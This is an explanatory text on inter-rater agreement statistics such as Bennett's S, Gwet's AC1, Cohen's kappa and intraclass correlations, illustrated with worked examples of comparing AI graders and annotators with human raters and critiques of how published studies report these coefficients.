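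*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports PABAK as more informative than kappa because most of the labels in its expert review were "correct". Three experts reviewed an AI model's annotations of 25 traces, the step-by-step records of AI agents' work. The experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, giving a PABAK of 0.853, and with the AI 95.7% of the time. If agreeing with the AI meant marking its annotation as correct, two experts who each marked a random 95.7% of annotations as correct would agree 91.8% of the time. The observed 92.6% is only slightly higher, so kappa would be about 0.10. The AI's annotations may well be good, but the PABAK of 0.853 is little evidence that the experts could reliably spot the bad ones.

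### How the number of categories changes S

If percent agreement stays the same, S rises with the number of categories. The effect is larger when agreement is low.

| Percent agreement | 2 categories | 3 categories | 6 categories | 11 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

This is reasonable when the raters use all the categories, because they are less likely to agree by chance with six options than with two. But in 1955 Scott, who proposed a rival coefficient, objected that unused categories also raise S. If a third option is added to a rubric with "deduction" and "no deduction", and neither rater ever picks it, S for 90% agreement rises from 0.80 to 0.85 even though the ratings are the same.

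Something similar seems to have happened in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks. To check the coding, two reviewers answered 30 questions about each of 46 papers. One question asked whether the benchmark covers everything in its definition of a skill or only a subset. The reviewers agreed 56.1% of the time, and the paper reports an S of 0.341, which it calls "Brennan–Prediger kappa". Those two figures imply three categories, but the paper's summary of the full review lists only two answers to this question, "subset" (253 times) and "comprehensive" (196 times). With two categories, S would be 0.12, so most of the reported value comes from counting an option that reviewers rarely or never chose.

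Warrens cites a reply by the statistician De Mast, who considers Scott's criticism misguided. There is a case for that view when raters considered an option and rejected it, because the option gave them another way to disagree. But a category that no sensible rater would choose doesn't do this, so counting it makes S too high. For example, if the largest deduction on a 10-point question is 3 points, only four of the eleven possible scores are plausible. With 50% exact agreement, S is 0.33 for four categories and 0.45 for eleven.

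Merging categories changes both percent agreement and q, so S can rise or fall. Warrens uses data from two neurologists who sorted 149 patients by whether multiple sclerosis was certain, probable, possible or doubtful. They agreed on 43% of patients, and S was 0.239. Merging "certain" and "probable" raises agreement to 68.5% and S to 0.527, because one neurologist often chose "certain" when the other chose "probable". Merging "certain" and "doubtful", which they seldom confused, lowers S to 0.185.

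Warrens's condition for merging two categories simplifies to a short rule. S rises if the share of items on which the raters split between those two categories is greater than

(1 − P) / (q − 1)²

For the neurologists, this threshold is 0.57/9, or 6.3%, and they split between "certain" and "probable" on 25.5% of patients. For the physics answers, with deductions grouped as none, minor or major, the threshold is 0.20/4, or 5%. The raters split between none and minor on 10% of answers and between minor and major on another 10%, so merging either pair raises S from 0.70 to 0.80.

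Warrens also proves that if there are at least three categories and agreement isn't perfect, there is always a merger of categories that raises S. The risk is greater with deductions, because raters disagree mostly between neighbouring levels, which are also the natural ones to merge. An analyst who tries several groupings and reports the one with the highest S can make almost any pair of raters look better. Fixing the levels before looking at the ratings avoids this.

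### Weighted S for ordered deductions

Ordinary S treats a disagreement between no fault and a minor fault as no better than one between no fault and a major fault. Weighted S gives partial credit for near misses instead. If two ratings are d levels apart, linear weights give a credit of 1 − d/(q − 1), and quadratic weights give 1 − d²/(q − 1)². Observed agreement becomes the average credit across the items. Chance agreement becomes the average credit across all q × q possible pairs of ratings, because raters who guess evenly produce each pair equally often. The rest of the formula stays the same:

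weighted S = (average credit − chance credit) / (1 − chance credit)

With three levels, linear weights give a credit of 1 for a match, 0.5 for ratings one level apart and 0 for ratings two levels apart. On the physics answers, the raters match on eight and are one level apart on two, so their average credit is 0.90. Of the nine possible pairs of ratings, three match, four are one level apart and two are two levels apart, so chance credit is 5/9, or 0.556. Weighted S is (0.90 − 0.556)/(1 − 0.556), or 0.775, compared with 0.70 without weights. Quadratic weights give a one-level disagreement a credit of 0.75, which raises weighted S to 0.85.

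Chance agreement is also 5/9 for GDPval's three possible verdicts. OpenAI's agreement measure uses the same linear credits, so its 65.7% for the automated grader and 70.8% for human experts correspond to weighted S values of 0.23 and 0.34.

For exact deductions, quadratic weights lead to a shorter formula:

weighted S = 1 − (mean squared difference) / ((q² − 1)/6)

With eleven possible deductions, the denominator is 20. The squared differences between raters A and B add up to 8 over ten answers, so the mean is 0.8 and weighted S is 1 − 0.8/20 = 0.96, compared with 0.45 for unweighted S. Reporting only the 0.96 would hide that the raters disagreed on half the answers, though mostly by a single point.

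Weighted S is also easy to inflate on a long scale. Its chance correction assumes that a guesser takes off 10 points as often as none, but real deductions are usually small. If the human takes 1 point off 5 answers in 100 and the AI never deducts, the mean squared difference is 0.05 and weighted S is 0.998, even though the AI missed every deduction.

### When even guessing is a fair assumption

The best-known defence of S comes from Brennan and Prediger, who in 1981 distinguished between fixed and free marginals. Marginals are fixed if raters know the category totals in advance, as when an examiner has to fail exactly 10 scripts out of 100. Brennan and Prediger accept Cohen's kappa in that case. If either rater can use any category any number of times, they suggest replacing kappa's chance term with 1/q, which gives S. Deduction scoring usually leaves raters free, since a typical rubric doesn't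 set how many answers should lose points.

This argument avoids one of kappa's oddities, which is that the raters' own totals can lower their score. That seems wrong when an examiner deducts often because the answers are bad, not to meet a quota. Warrens reports De Mast's related view that kappa measures how well one rating predicts the other, rather than agreement itself, and that S is the only agreement measure with some justification under De Mast's statistical model.

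However, raters who are free to choose any category don't necessarily guess evenly. An examiner who expects few faults will probably leave an answer at full marks when unsure. Suppose again that both raters recognise the right category on 80% of answers, but on the rest each deducts at random only one time in ten. They then match on 82% of the answers they guess, overall agreement is 96.4%, and S is 0.93. S is higher than the share of answers the raters recognised (0.80), and the gap grows as they deduct less often when guessing.

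S is steadier than kappa when faults are rare. If one rater in the sample with rare deductions had missed two of the five shared faults, kappa would have fallen from 0.44 to 0.27, but S only from 0.80 to 0.76. This makes S useful for tracking how often two raters disagree, particularly where a wrong deduction and a missed one do equal harm. But S is steady because it counts every disagreement equally, even when two of only five shared faults are lost.

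Brennan and Prediger also suggested a baseline for validity studies, which compare a rater with an accepted standard. If the aim is to test whether the rater does better than someone who always gives the most common answer, chance agreement is that answer's share in the standard. For the AI that never deducts, both agreement and this baseline are 95%, so it scores zero. The AI that finds four of the five faults scores (0.93 − 0.95) / 0.05, or −0.40, because its six deductions on answers that the human passed outnumber the four faults it finds. The same grader's kappa is 0.50. Which result is more useful depends on whether a missed fault matters more than an unjustified deduction.

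### Gwet's AC1

AC1 also assumes that raters guess, but only on items they find hard, and it estimates the amount of guessing from the ratings. With two categories, its chance agreement is

2π(1 − π)

where π is the average of the two raters' deduction rates. This is 50% when raters deduct on half of the answers, 18% when they deduct on a tenth and 9.5% when they deduct on a twentieth. Kappa's chance agreement moves the other way, from 50% to 82% and 90.5%. As *Multi-Label Agreement* points out, the word "chance" can obscure the fact that these figures come from a model of how raters behave and not from observing them. All three coefficients see the same ratings and differ only in what they assume about guessing.

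Here are the results for the two AI graders, each compared with a human who deducts on 5 of 100 answers.

| | AI that never deducts | AI that finds 4 of 5 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 95% | 93% |
| Bennett's S | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| AC1 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.50 |

AC1 gives the useless grader an even higher value than S does. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao, who recommended AC1 for small, skewed samples because it often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. But as the table shows, a stable value can still be misleading.

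Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, used AC1 for yes/no items and AC2, its weighted version, for ordered ones when they tested AI-written descriptions of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. In their method, an AI model writes a case around a plan of up to five psychological components, such as negative beliefs or a sense of current threat. Two doctors read 330 cases and marked which components each contained. Oren and colleagues chose AC1 and AC2 because six of the 18 rated features were present at least 85% of the time under at least one way of generating the cases.

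For cases written with the full method, AC1 between the doctors' marks and the plan ranged from 0.64 to 0.86, depending on the component and the doctor. The lowest value is only slightly above the 0.60 that a reader would get by ticking every component without opening the file. The method includes each component with a probability of 70%, so that reader would match the plan about 70% of the time. The same reader's S would be 0.40, and kappa would be zero.

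The study's comparison with cases the AI model wrote from demographic details alone is better evidence than these values. The doctors' agreement with the plan fell sharply for those cases, in one instance to an AC1 of −0.52. A reader who ticked everything would have scored the same on both sets. In another test, an AI judge looked for 20 possible causal links between components, about half of which were in the plan. AC1 was 0.41 for the full method and 0.06 for demographics alone. The Matthews correlation, which like kappa is zero when ratings are unrelated to the items, was 0.41 and 0.01. The choice of coefficient made little difference because the categories were nearly balanced.

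### A test against known reliability

*Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) tested the coefficients on human ratings with known right answers, whereas arguments about chance agreement usually rest on formulas or invented examples. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, producing 9,950 pairs of ratings. The researchers used these pairs to build 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each. The sessions varied in the number of categories (2, 4, 6 or 8), how evenly the right answers were split and how hard the task was. In the hardest sessions, the longest bar was one pixel longer than the next longest.

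Because the researchers had set the bar lengths, they could tell when two raters agreed on a wrong answer. They assumed that people who guessed chose evenly between the two longest bars, so for every chance match on the wrong bar there should be one on the right bar. They therefore calculated chance agreement as twice the agreement on wrong answers, and subtracted it from percent agreement to get true reliability.

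| Sessions | True reliability | Percent agreement | S | AC1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.555 | 0.685 | 0.556 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 2 categories | 0.537 | 0.701 | 0.402 | 0.470 | 0.232 |
| 8 categories | 0.578 | 0.686 | 0.641 | 0.664 | 0.257 |
| Even split | 0.550 | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.592 | 0.372 |
| 99 to 1 split | 0.560 | 0.690 | 0.561 | 0.619 | 0.044 |
| Easiest task | 0.824 | 0.844 | 0.782 | 0.810 | 0.484 |
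| Hardest task | 0.142 | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.389 | 0.022 |

S is almost exactly right on average, but only because it is too low with two categories and too high with eight, and these errors cancel out. Its average error in a single session was 0.096, slightly worse than AC1's 0.093 but better than the 0.130 for percent agreement and 0.324 for kappa. Percent agreement best tracked differences between sessions, with a squared correlation with true reliability of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for AC1, 0.69 for S and 0.31 for kappa.

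The results support Scott's objection. The extra categories were short bars, which raters chose in fewer than 3% of their decisions. Adding them hardly changed true reliability, yet S rose from 0.402 to 0.641. The results also support kappa's critics. Kappa fell from 0.372 to 0.044 as the split became more uneven, although the raters performed equally well.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that percent agreement and AC1 deserve more trust and kappa less. That conclusion goes too far for marking where faults are rare. Their raters didn't know how uneven the split was, so they couldn't default to the common answer, as an examiner can. The definition of true reliability also depends on even guessing. If two graders never deduct and 5% of answers are faulty, they agree on everything and are wrong together on 5%. By this definition, chance agreement is then 10% and their true reliability is 0.90,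 so a coefficient that gave these graders a high value would look accurate in such a test. Zhao and colleagues warn that their visual task doesn't represent all tasks, and they call for experiments in which raters have expectations about how common each answer is.

### S in studies of AI

In *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents*, Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues (2024) used S to measure how well human raters agreed about a Google AI agent that answers questions about fitness tracker data. At least three people rated each response. S ranged from 0.208, for whether a response showed relevant knowledge, to 0.972, for whether it could cause harm.

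An S of 0.683 means that the raters achieved 68.3% of the possible improvement over guessing evenly among the categories, however many there are. The paper describes this score as agreement "68.3% better" than chance, which is true only with two categories. The score is for a yes/no question about whether the response interpreted the user's data properly, so it corresponds to 84.2% agreement, which is 68.3% more than the 50% expected by chance. With five categories, the same S would mean 74.6% agreement, nearly four times the 20% expected by chance.

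S does not take account of how the ratings are distributed across the categories, although Merrill and colleagues also write that it does. On the harm question, S was 0.972, which corresponds to 98.6% agreement. But raters judged over 99% of responses harmless, and two raters who each called a random 0.7% of responses harmful would agree just as often. The highest S in the study is therefore the weakest evidence that raters could recognise what they were looking for. The much lower S of 0.208 for relevant knowledge corresponds to 60.4% agreement, which does indicate a problem.

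Some of the study's other questions had a third option, "N/A". S was 0.529 for the question of whether the code's final answer avoided made-up information. That means the raters agreed 76.5% of the time if the calculation used two categories, but 68.6% if it used three. Without knowing q, the number of categories, a reader can't calculate from S how often the raters agreed.

Verbal labels cause a similar problem. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) reports the Brennan–Prediger coefficient for four rounds of labelling and describes the results with a scale that Landis and Koch devised for kappa. On that scale, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". For S, the bottom of that range corresponds to 80.5% agreement with two categories but only 65% with ten. The label also doesn't reflect how common each category is.

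*Measuring what Matters* chose S because many of its categories were unbalanced, and called it more robust than kappa in that situation. But S can hide how little agreement exceeds chance, as two of the paper's yes/no questions show. Reviewers agreed 92.7% of the time on whether a paper's claims matched its definitions (S = 0.854) and 80.5% of the time on whether it compared AI models with humans (S = 0.610). Across the full review, the answer to the claims question was "yes" for 435 papers and "no" for only 18. Reviewers answering at random at those rates would agree 92.4% of the time, so the actual reviewers achieved only about 4% of the possible improvement over chance. Answers to the human comparison question split 146 to 305, which gives a chance agreement of 56%, and reviewers achieved about 55% of the possible improvement. These estimates assume that the double-coded papers resembled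 the rest, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that S ranked the two questions in the wrong order.

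## How ICC(3,1) is calculated from point deductions and what it measures

Unlike ordinary S, the intraclass correlation (ICC) reflects how far apart two deductions are. It is high when most of the spread in the deductions comes from differences between the answers rather than inconsistency between the raters.

*Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) describes six versions of the ICC. When applied to the same ratings of six targets by four judges, they gave values from 0.17 to 0.91, with ICC(3,1) at 0.71. An ICC value therefore means very little unless the version is also reported.

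### What the 3 and the 1 stand for

The 3 refers to Shrout and Fleiss's third model, the two-way mixed model. It is two-way because every rater scores every item, so the analysis can separate differences between items from differences between raters. It is mixed because it treats the items as a random sample from a larger population, such as all the answers students might give to a question, but treats the raters as fixed, meaning that they are the only raters of interest. The 1 means that the coefficient describes a single rater's score, not an average of several.

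AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlations under the Mixed Factorial Design* gives the example of comparing a new measuring instrument with an existing one when nobody is considering a third. Testing an AI grader against a human can be similar. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026), three instructors and four AI models marked 1,200 exam answers. The instructors' rubric listed common errors and the deduction for each. The study used ICC(3,1) to compare each model with the human consensus because the four models were the systems under test, not a sample of all possible models. Gemini 3.0 Pro with the rubric had the highest value, 0.888.

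Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed, because the raters in a study are rarely the only people who could do the job. If they were, it would be unclear what the result generalises to. This objection seems stronger for the human rater than for the AI. A university may plan to use one version of a model, but the lecturer it is compared with is usually one of many who could mark the exam. A high ICC(3,1) with that lecturer doesn't establish that the AI would agree as closely with another.

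However, the number is the same whether we call the raters fixed or random. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, show that both models lead to the same formula for consistency. They call it ICC(C,1), a name from the statisticians McGraw and Wong in which C stands for consistency. SPSS also takes its versions from McGraw and Wong, according to R Documentation's *ICC*, and the matching one is the two-way, consistency, single-rater version. Measuring absolute agreement instead of consistency, as ICC(2,1) does, changes the number.

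### Splitting a deduction into four parts

Suppose a human and an AI model mark the same six answers to a 10-point question. These are their deductions.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2.67 |
| AI | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4.67 |
| Mean of the two | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 7 | 3.67 |

The two-way model splits each deduction into four parts:

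deduction = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + residual

The overall mean is the average of all twelve deductions, 3.67. The item effect is how many more points an answer loses than the average answer. Answer 4 loses 4.5 points on average, so its item effect is 0.83. The rater effect is how many more points a rater deducts per answer than the average rater, which is +1 for the AI and −1 for the human. The residual is what remains of a deduction after subtracting the other three parts. The AI deducted 6 points from answer 4, and the other three parts add up to 5.5, so the residual is 0.5.

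A residual can arise in two ways. The AI may deduct the extra half point every time it marks answer 4 because of something particular to that answer, such as an unusual method. Or the extra deduction may be noise that would disappear if the AI marked the answer again. We can't tell which if each rater marks each answer only once.

Having raters mark the same items twice can separate lasting differences between raters from random noise. In an example from AgreeStat, four chiropractors each measured the position of a spinal condition twice in 16 patients. The ICC was 0.49 between different chiropractors and 0.51 between two measurements by the same chiropractor. Apart from any constant differences between them, the chiropractors disagreed with each other barely more than with themselves, so most of the disagreement was noise. Repeated marking costs much less with an AI than with human raters.

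### Calculating the mean squares and the ICC

The ICC compares two mean squares. A mean square is a sum of squared differences divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of those differences that can vary independently.

The between-item mean square, MSB, measures how much the answers differ. We subtract the overall mean of 3.67 from each answer's mean, square the results and add the squares, which gives 24.83. We then multiply by the number of raters to get 49.67 and divide by one less than the number of answers, so MSB = 49.67 / 5 = 9.93.

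The residual mean square, MSE, measures how much the raters disagree after accounting for one being harsher on average. The AI deducts 2 points more than the human on four of the answers, which equals the difference between their averages, so the residuals for those answers are zero. The gap is 1 point on answer 3 and 3 points on answer 4, which leaves residuals of 0.5 or −0.5 for each rater. The four squared residuals add up to 1. The degrees of freedom are (n − 1)(k − 1), where n is the number of items and k the number of raters. Here that is 5 × 1 = 5, so MSE is 1/5 = 0.20.

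| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between answers | 49.67 | 5 | 9.93 |
| Difference between raters' averages | 12.00 | 1 | 12.00 |
| Residual | 1.00 | 5 | 0.20 |

The formula uses the first and last rows:

ICC(3,1) = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSE)

With two raters, ICC(3,1) is (9.93 − 0.20) / (9.93 + 0.20) = 0.96. The formula does not use the middle row, which contains the AI's extra harshness.

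We subtract MSE because noise would make the answers' means vary a little even if all the answers were equally good. Liljequist and colleagues explain that MSB estimates k times the variance between answers, plus the residual variance. Subtracting MSE and dividing by k leaves the variance between answers, which is 9.73 / 2 = 4.87. The ICC is this variance divided by the sum of itself and the residual variance, or 4.87 / (4.87 + 0.20).

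The human and the AI never give the same deduction, so their percent agreement is zero and S is −0.10 with eleven categories. Raters A and B agreed exactly on half of the ten physics answers from earlier, but their ICC(3,1) is slightly lower than the human and the AI's, at 0.94, because the gap between their deductions varies more.

An ICC can be easier to interpret when converted back into points. Taking the square roots of the two variances, the answers typically differ from their average by about 2.2 points, and the noise in a single deduction is about 0.45 points, a fifth as much. Liljequist and colleagues calculate that an ICC of 0.80 allows the noise to be half as large as the spread between items. Keeping it below a tenth of the spread would require an ICC of about 0.99. With a spread of 2.2 points, an ICC of 0.80 would mean noise of 1.1 points in each deduction, enough to move a student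 across a grade boundary.

### The confidence interval

Six answers are too few to estimate the ICC precisely. If the AI had taken 4 points off the last answer instead of 8, ICC(3,1) would have been 0.59.

Shrout and Fleiss's method for a 95% confidence interval starts with the ratio of the mean squares, F = MSB / MSE, which is 49.67 here. We then look up a value in the F distribution, which describes how much such a ratio varies by chance. With 5 degrees of freedom for each mean square, the ratio would exceed 7.15 only 2.5% of the time if the answers didn't differ at all. Dividing F by 7.15 gives 6.95, and multiplying it by 7.15 gives 355. The last step converts both numbers to the scale of the ICC:

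limit = (F − 1) / (F + k − 1)

The lower limit is 5.95 / 7.95 = 0.75 and the upper limit is 354 / 356 = 0.99. With more than two raters, the two mean squares have different degrees of freedom, so we look up a separate F value for each limit, reversing the order of the degrees of freedom for the upper one.

The interval narrows as the number of items grows, and it is much wider for moderate ICCs than for very high ones. The next table gives 95% intervals for two raters.

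| Number of answers | ICC(3,1) of 0.96 | ICC(3,1) of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.75 to 0.99 | −0.12 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.38 to 0.87 |
| 60 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.54 to 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.62 to 0.76 |

Adding raters also narrows the confidence interval, but not enough to make up for a small sample. Shrout and Fleiss's example has four judges but only six targets. Stata's *icc*, a manual page for the statistics program, gives a confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.95 for the example's ICC of 0.71, a range that runs from nearly useless to excellent.

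AlGhamdi reports an ICC of 0.96 between two runs of Claude Code on 15 exam papers. If this is ICC(3,1), its confidence interval is about 0.89 to 0.99, so even the lower limit is high. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues found an ICC of 0.888 with 1,200 answers, and the same method gives an interval of about 0.88 to 0.90.

The exam had 16 exercises, so many answers came from the same students. This probably makes the last interval too narrow, as it would for S. The method also assumes that item effects and residuals follow a normal distribution, but deductions often don't, because many answers lose no points.

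Software usually reports the interval alongside a significance test, which uses the same F to test whether the ICC is zero. A significant result shows only that the raters' deductions have something in common, so the lower limit of the interval is more useful for deciding whether an AI grader is consistent enough.

### How it differs from Pearson's correlation

With only two raters there is a shorter formula, which de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, use:

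ICC(3,1) = 2 × covariance / (variance of one rater + variance of the other)

The covariance measures how much two raters' deductions rise and fall together. For each answer, we subtract each rater's average from their deduction and multiply the two differences. We then add up the products and divide by one less than the number of answers. For the human and the AI, the covariance is 4.87 and the variances are 4.67 and 5.47, so the ICC is 9.73 / 10.13 = 0.96, as before.

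The two formulas match because, with two raters, MSB is the average of their variances plus their covariance, and MSE is that average minus the covariance. MSB − MSE is therefore twice the covariance, and MSB + MSE is the sum of the variances.

Pearson's correlation, r, is the usual measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances. For the six answers, r is 0.964 and the ICC is 0.961.

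ICC(3,1) and r both ignore a constant offset between raters, because they measure each rater's deductions relative to that rater's own average. In AlGhamdi's comparison of AI and human marks, r was 0.97 even though the AI gave 0.68 marks more on average on a 20-mark exam. ICC(3,1) can therefore be higher for two raters whose scores are far apart than for two whose scores are close. In an AgreeStat example, one pair of raters differs by 5 or 6 points on all six subjects and has an ICC(3,1) of 0.97, while another pair never differs by more than 2 points and has an ICC(3,1) of 0.69.

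The coefficients differ when one rater spreads the deductions more widely. Suppose an AI always deducts exactly twice as much as the human, so that its deductions are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 on a question worth more points. The two sets lie on a straight line, so r is 1, but ICC(3,1) is only 0.80. If one rater's standard deviation is c times the other's,

ICC(3,1) = r × 2c / (1 + c²)

When r is positive, the ICC equals r if the two raters' scores have the same spread and is lower otherwise. It is about 95% of r when one rater's standard deviation is 1.4 times the other's (c = 1.4), 80% when c is 2, and 60% when c is 3.

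Unequal spread should count against an AI if students receive its marks unchanged, or with the same number of points added for everyone. Students with weak answers then lose far more points than they would from the human, so the ICC should be lower. If the university plans to rescale the AI's deductions, for instance by halving them all, r is a better guide to the result. The university then needs to check the scaling factor on new answers, because the factor that best fits a small sample may not fit the next exam.

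Quadratic weighted kappa, which Yang and colleagues used for the counselling dialogues, is also closely related to the ICC. In the formula De Raadt and colleagues give, the numerator is twice the covariance, as in the ICC, but the denominator has an extra term for the difference between the raters' averages. Unequal spread and a constant offset therefore both lower kappa. For the six answers it is 0.65, compared with an ICC of 0.96.

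The choice often matters less with real ratings. De Raadt and colleagues describe two observers who rated the same teacher on 35 aspects of teaching, using a four-level scale. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.77, ICC(3,1) was 0.81 and r was 0.83, but unweighted kappa was only 0.61.

### Negative values and reversed scales

With two raters, the ICC is negative when the covariance of their deductions is negative, that is, when one rater tends to deduct more where the other deducts less. MSE is then larger than MSB. The lowest possible value with k raters is −1/(k − 1), which is −1 for two raters and −0.33 for four.

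Small negative values are usually due to chance. If two raters' deductions are unrelated, ICC(3,1) will be negative about half the time. With 10 answers, it will fall between −0.60 and 0.60 in 95% of samples, and with 100 answers, between −0.20 and 0.20. Liljequist and colleagues treat a negative result as a bad estimate, because the variance between items can't be less than zero. Shrout and Fleiss point out that in their version of the mixed model, the true value can also be negative. That could happen if a human deducts points for long-winded answers and an AI deducts points for brief ones.

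A strongly negative value more likely means that someone has mixed up deductions and marks. If the AI's scores for the six answers were recorded as the marks remaining after deductions (8, 7, 7, 4, 4 and 2), their ICC with the human's deductions would be −0.96.

The ICC is the same whether both raters' results are recorded as marks or as deductions, as long as every answer has the same full mark. If the full mark varies, the ICC can be much higher for marks than for deductions. Here are four answers, two to a 2-point question and two to a 10-point question.

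| Answer | Full mark | Human deducts | AI deducts | Human's mark | AI's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The two raters' deductions are unrelated, and their ICC(3,1) is zero. The ICC of their marks is 0.98, because both raters give high marks to the 10-point question and low marks to the 2-point question. Almost all of that consistency comes from the questions' different point values, not from the raters' judgement. The questions in the Linux exam were worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points, so an ICC calculated from the raw marks would partly reflect those differences. Calculating the ICC separately for each question avoids this.

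### Every rater has to score every item

The formulas above work only if the table of ratings has no gaps. AI graders can leave gaps by failing to read an answer or by returning text without a score. Stata drops any item that lacks a rating. AgreeStat describes a more complicated method that keeps the remaining ratings by estimating the variances from the incomplete data.

Dropping items is harmless if scores are missing at random, but an AI is more likely to fail to score messy or unusual answers. An ICC calculated from the remaining items then measures the AI's consistency only on legible work. Entering a zero for a missing score would be worse, because a deduction of zero means that the rater found no fault.

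Missing ratings can also go unnoticed. Suppose three teaching assistants each mark a third of the exams, and an analyst puts all their deductions in one column labelled "human". The table looks complete, but that column combines three raters. Students marked by a harsh assistant lose more points than those marked by a lenient one, and this difference doesn't cancel out as it would if one person had marked every exam. Ten Hove and colleagues show that when raters score different items, part of the difference in their harshness counts as error even in a consistency ICC. The AI may then look less consistent than it is. It would be better to compare the AI with each assistant separately, or to have all three mark the same answers.

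### The averaged form, ICC(3,k)

ICC(3,k) is the reliability of the average of all k raters' scores:

ICC(3,k) = (MSB − MSE) / MSB

For the six answers, the consistency of the averaged deductions (1, 2, 2.5, 4.5, 5 and 7) is 9.73 / 9.93 = 0.98. This would be the right figure if the university had both the human and the AI mark every answer and deducted the average. If the AI will mark alone, the right figure is 0.96.

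ICC(3,k) is the same as Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use to check whether the questions in a questionnaire measure the same thing. In Shrout and Fleiss's model, ICC(3,k) is valid only if raters don't react in their own ways to particular items, so that the residuals contain only noise.

Here the two forms hardly differ, because there are only two raters and they are very consistent. With more raters or lower consistency, the gap can be large. The Spearman–Brown formula converts one into the other:

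ICC of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

where the ICC on the right is the single-rater value. An averaged ICC of 0.90 corresponds to 0.82 for a single rater if there are two raters, 0.64 if there are five and 0.47 if there are ten. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study by Bayes in which 30 observers rated how warm 15 people seemed. The average rating had a reliability of 0.90, which Bayes reported correctly. But Bayes then drew conclusions about individual observers, whose reliability was below 0.30.

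In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored Korean essays written by students and by AI models. For organisation, the ICC was 0.621 for one reader and 0.831 for the mean of three. These are absolute-agreement ICCs, but the conversion between single-reader and mean values is the same. For content, the ICC was 0.623 for the mean of three readers, which converts to only 0.36 for one reader, compared with 0.621 for organisation.

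The averaged form of the ICC also rises when a study adds raters, even if they are no better than the existing ones. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) compares the ICC for four human raters of physics exams with the ICC for the same four plus GPT-4o. Both ICCs measure the reliability of the raters' average score. If single-rater reliability were 0.60 in both groups, the averaged ICC would rise from 0.86 to 0.88 just from adding a fifth rater. An increase of that size therefore wouldn't show that GPT-4o had improved the marking, and the averaged ICC doesn't measure GPT-4o's own reliability.

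Repeated runs of one AI model raise the same issue. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats five runs of an AI grader as five raters and distinguishes the ICC of a single run from the ICC of the five-run average. The ICC of the average applies only if students receive the average score from five runs.

Software makes it easy to quote the wrong form. Stata prints both, one above the other, labelled "Individual" and "Average". For Shrout and Fleiss's four judges, the individual consistency value is 0.71 and the average is 0.91, and someone who wanted the reliability of a single judge could copy the 0.91 by mistake.

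## Choosing between consistency and absolute agreement

In the six-answer example, the AI deducts 2 points more than the human on average, yet their ICC(3,1) is 0.96 because this form of the ICC ignores differences between the raters' averages. Whether that is acceptable depends on how people will use the marks. Shrout and Fleiss suggest asking whether the same raters scored every item and whether differences between their averages matter for the result.

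In their example, four judges rated six targets. The reliability of a single judge is 0.17, 0.29 or 0.71, depending on the form of the ICC, although all three values come from the same mean squares.

| Source of variation | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|
| Between targets | 5 | 11.24 |
| Within targets | 18 | 6.26 |
| Between judges | 3 | 32.49 |
| Residual | 15 | 1.02 |

The "within targets" row combines the two rows below it. It measures how far the judges' ratings of a target lie from that target's average, whether because some judges are harsher or because of noise.

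### Different raters for different items

Suppose a large group of teaching assistants shares the marking, and a different pair marks each answer. If one answer loses more points than another, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the answers and how much from the assistants who happened to mark them. The one-way form of the ICC is for this design, and it treats harshness as part of the noise:

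ICC(1,1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

MSB is the between-item mean square, MSW is the within-item mean square, and k is the number of ratings per item. For the four judges, ICC(1,1) is (11.24 − 6.26) / (11.24 + 3 × 6.26), or 0.17.

ICC(1,1) is the wrong form for their data because every judge rated every target, and Shrout and Fleiss warn that it then tends to be too low. When each item has its own raters, some items get harsh raters and others lenient ones, which spreads the items' averages further apart. Subtracting MSW removes that extra spread. When the same judges rate everything, there is no extra spread, so the formula subtracts too much. Liljequist and colleagues show that, in that case, ICC(1,1) estimates neither agreement nor consistency if the raters' levels differ. For the six answers it is 0.64, lower than either of the other forms.

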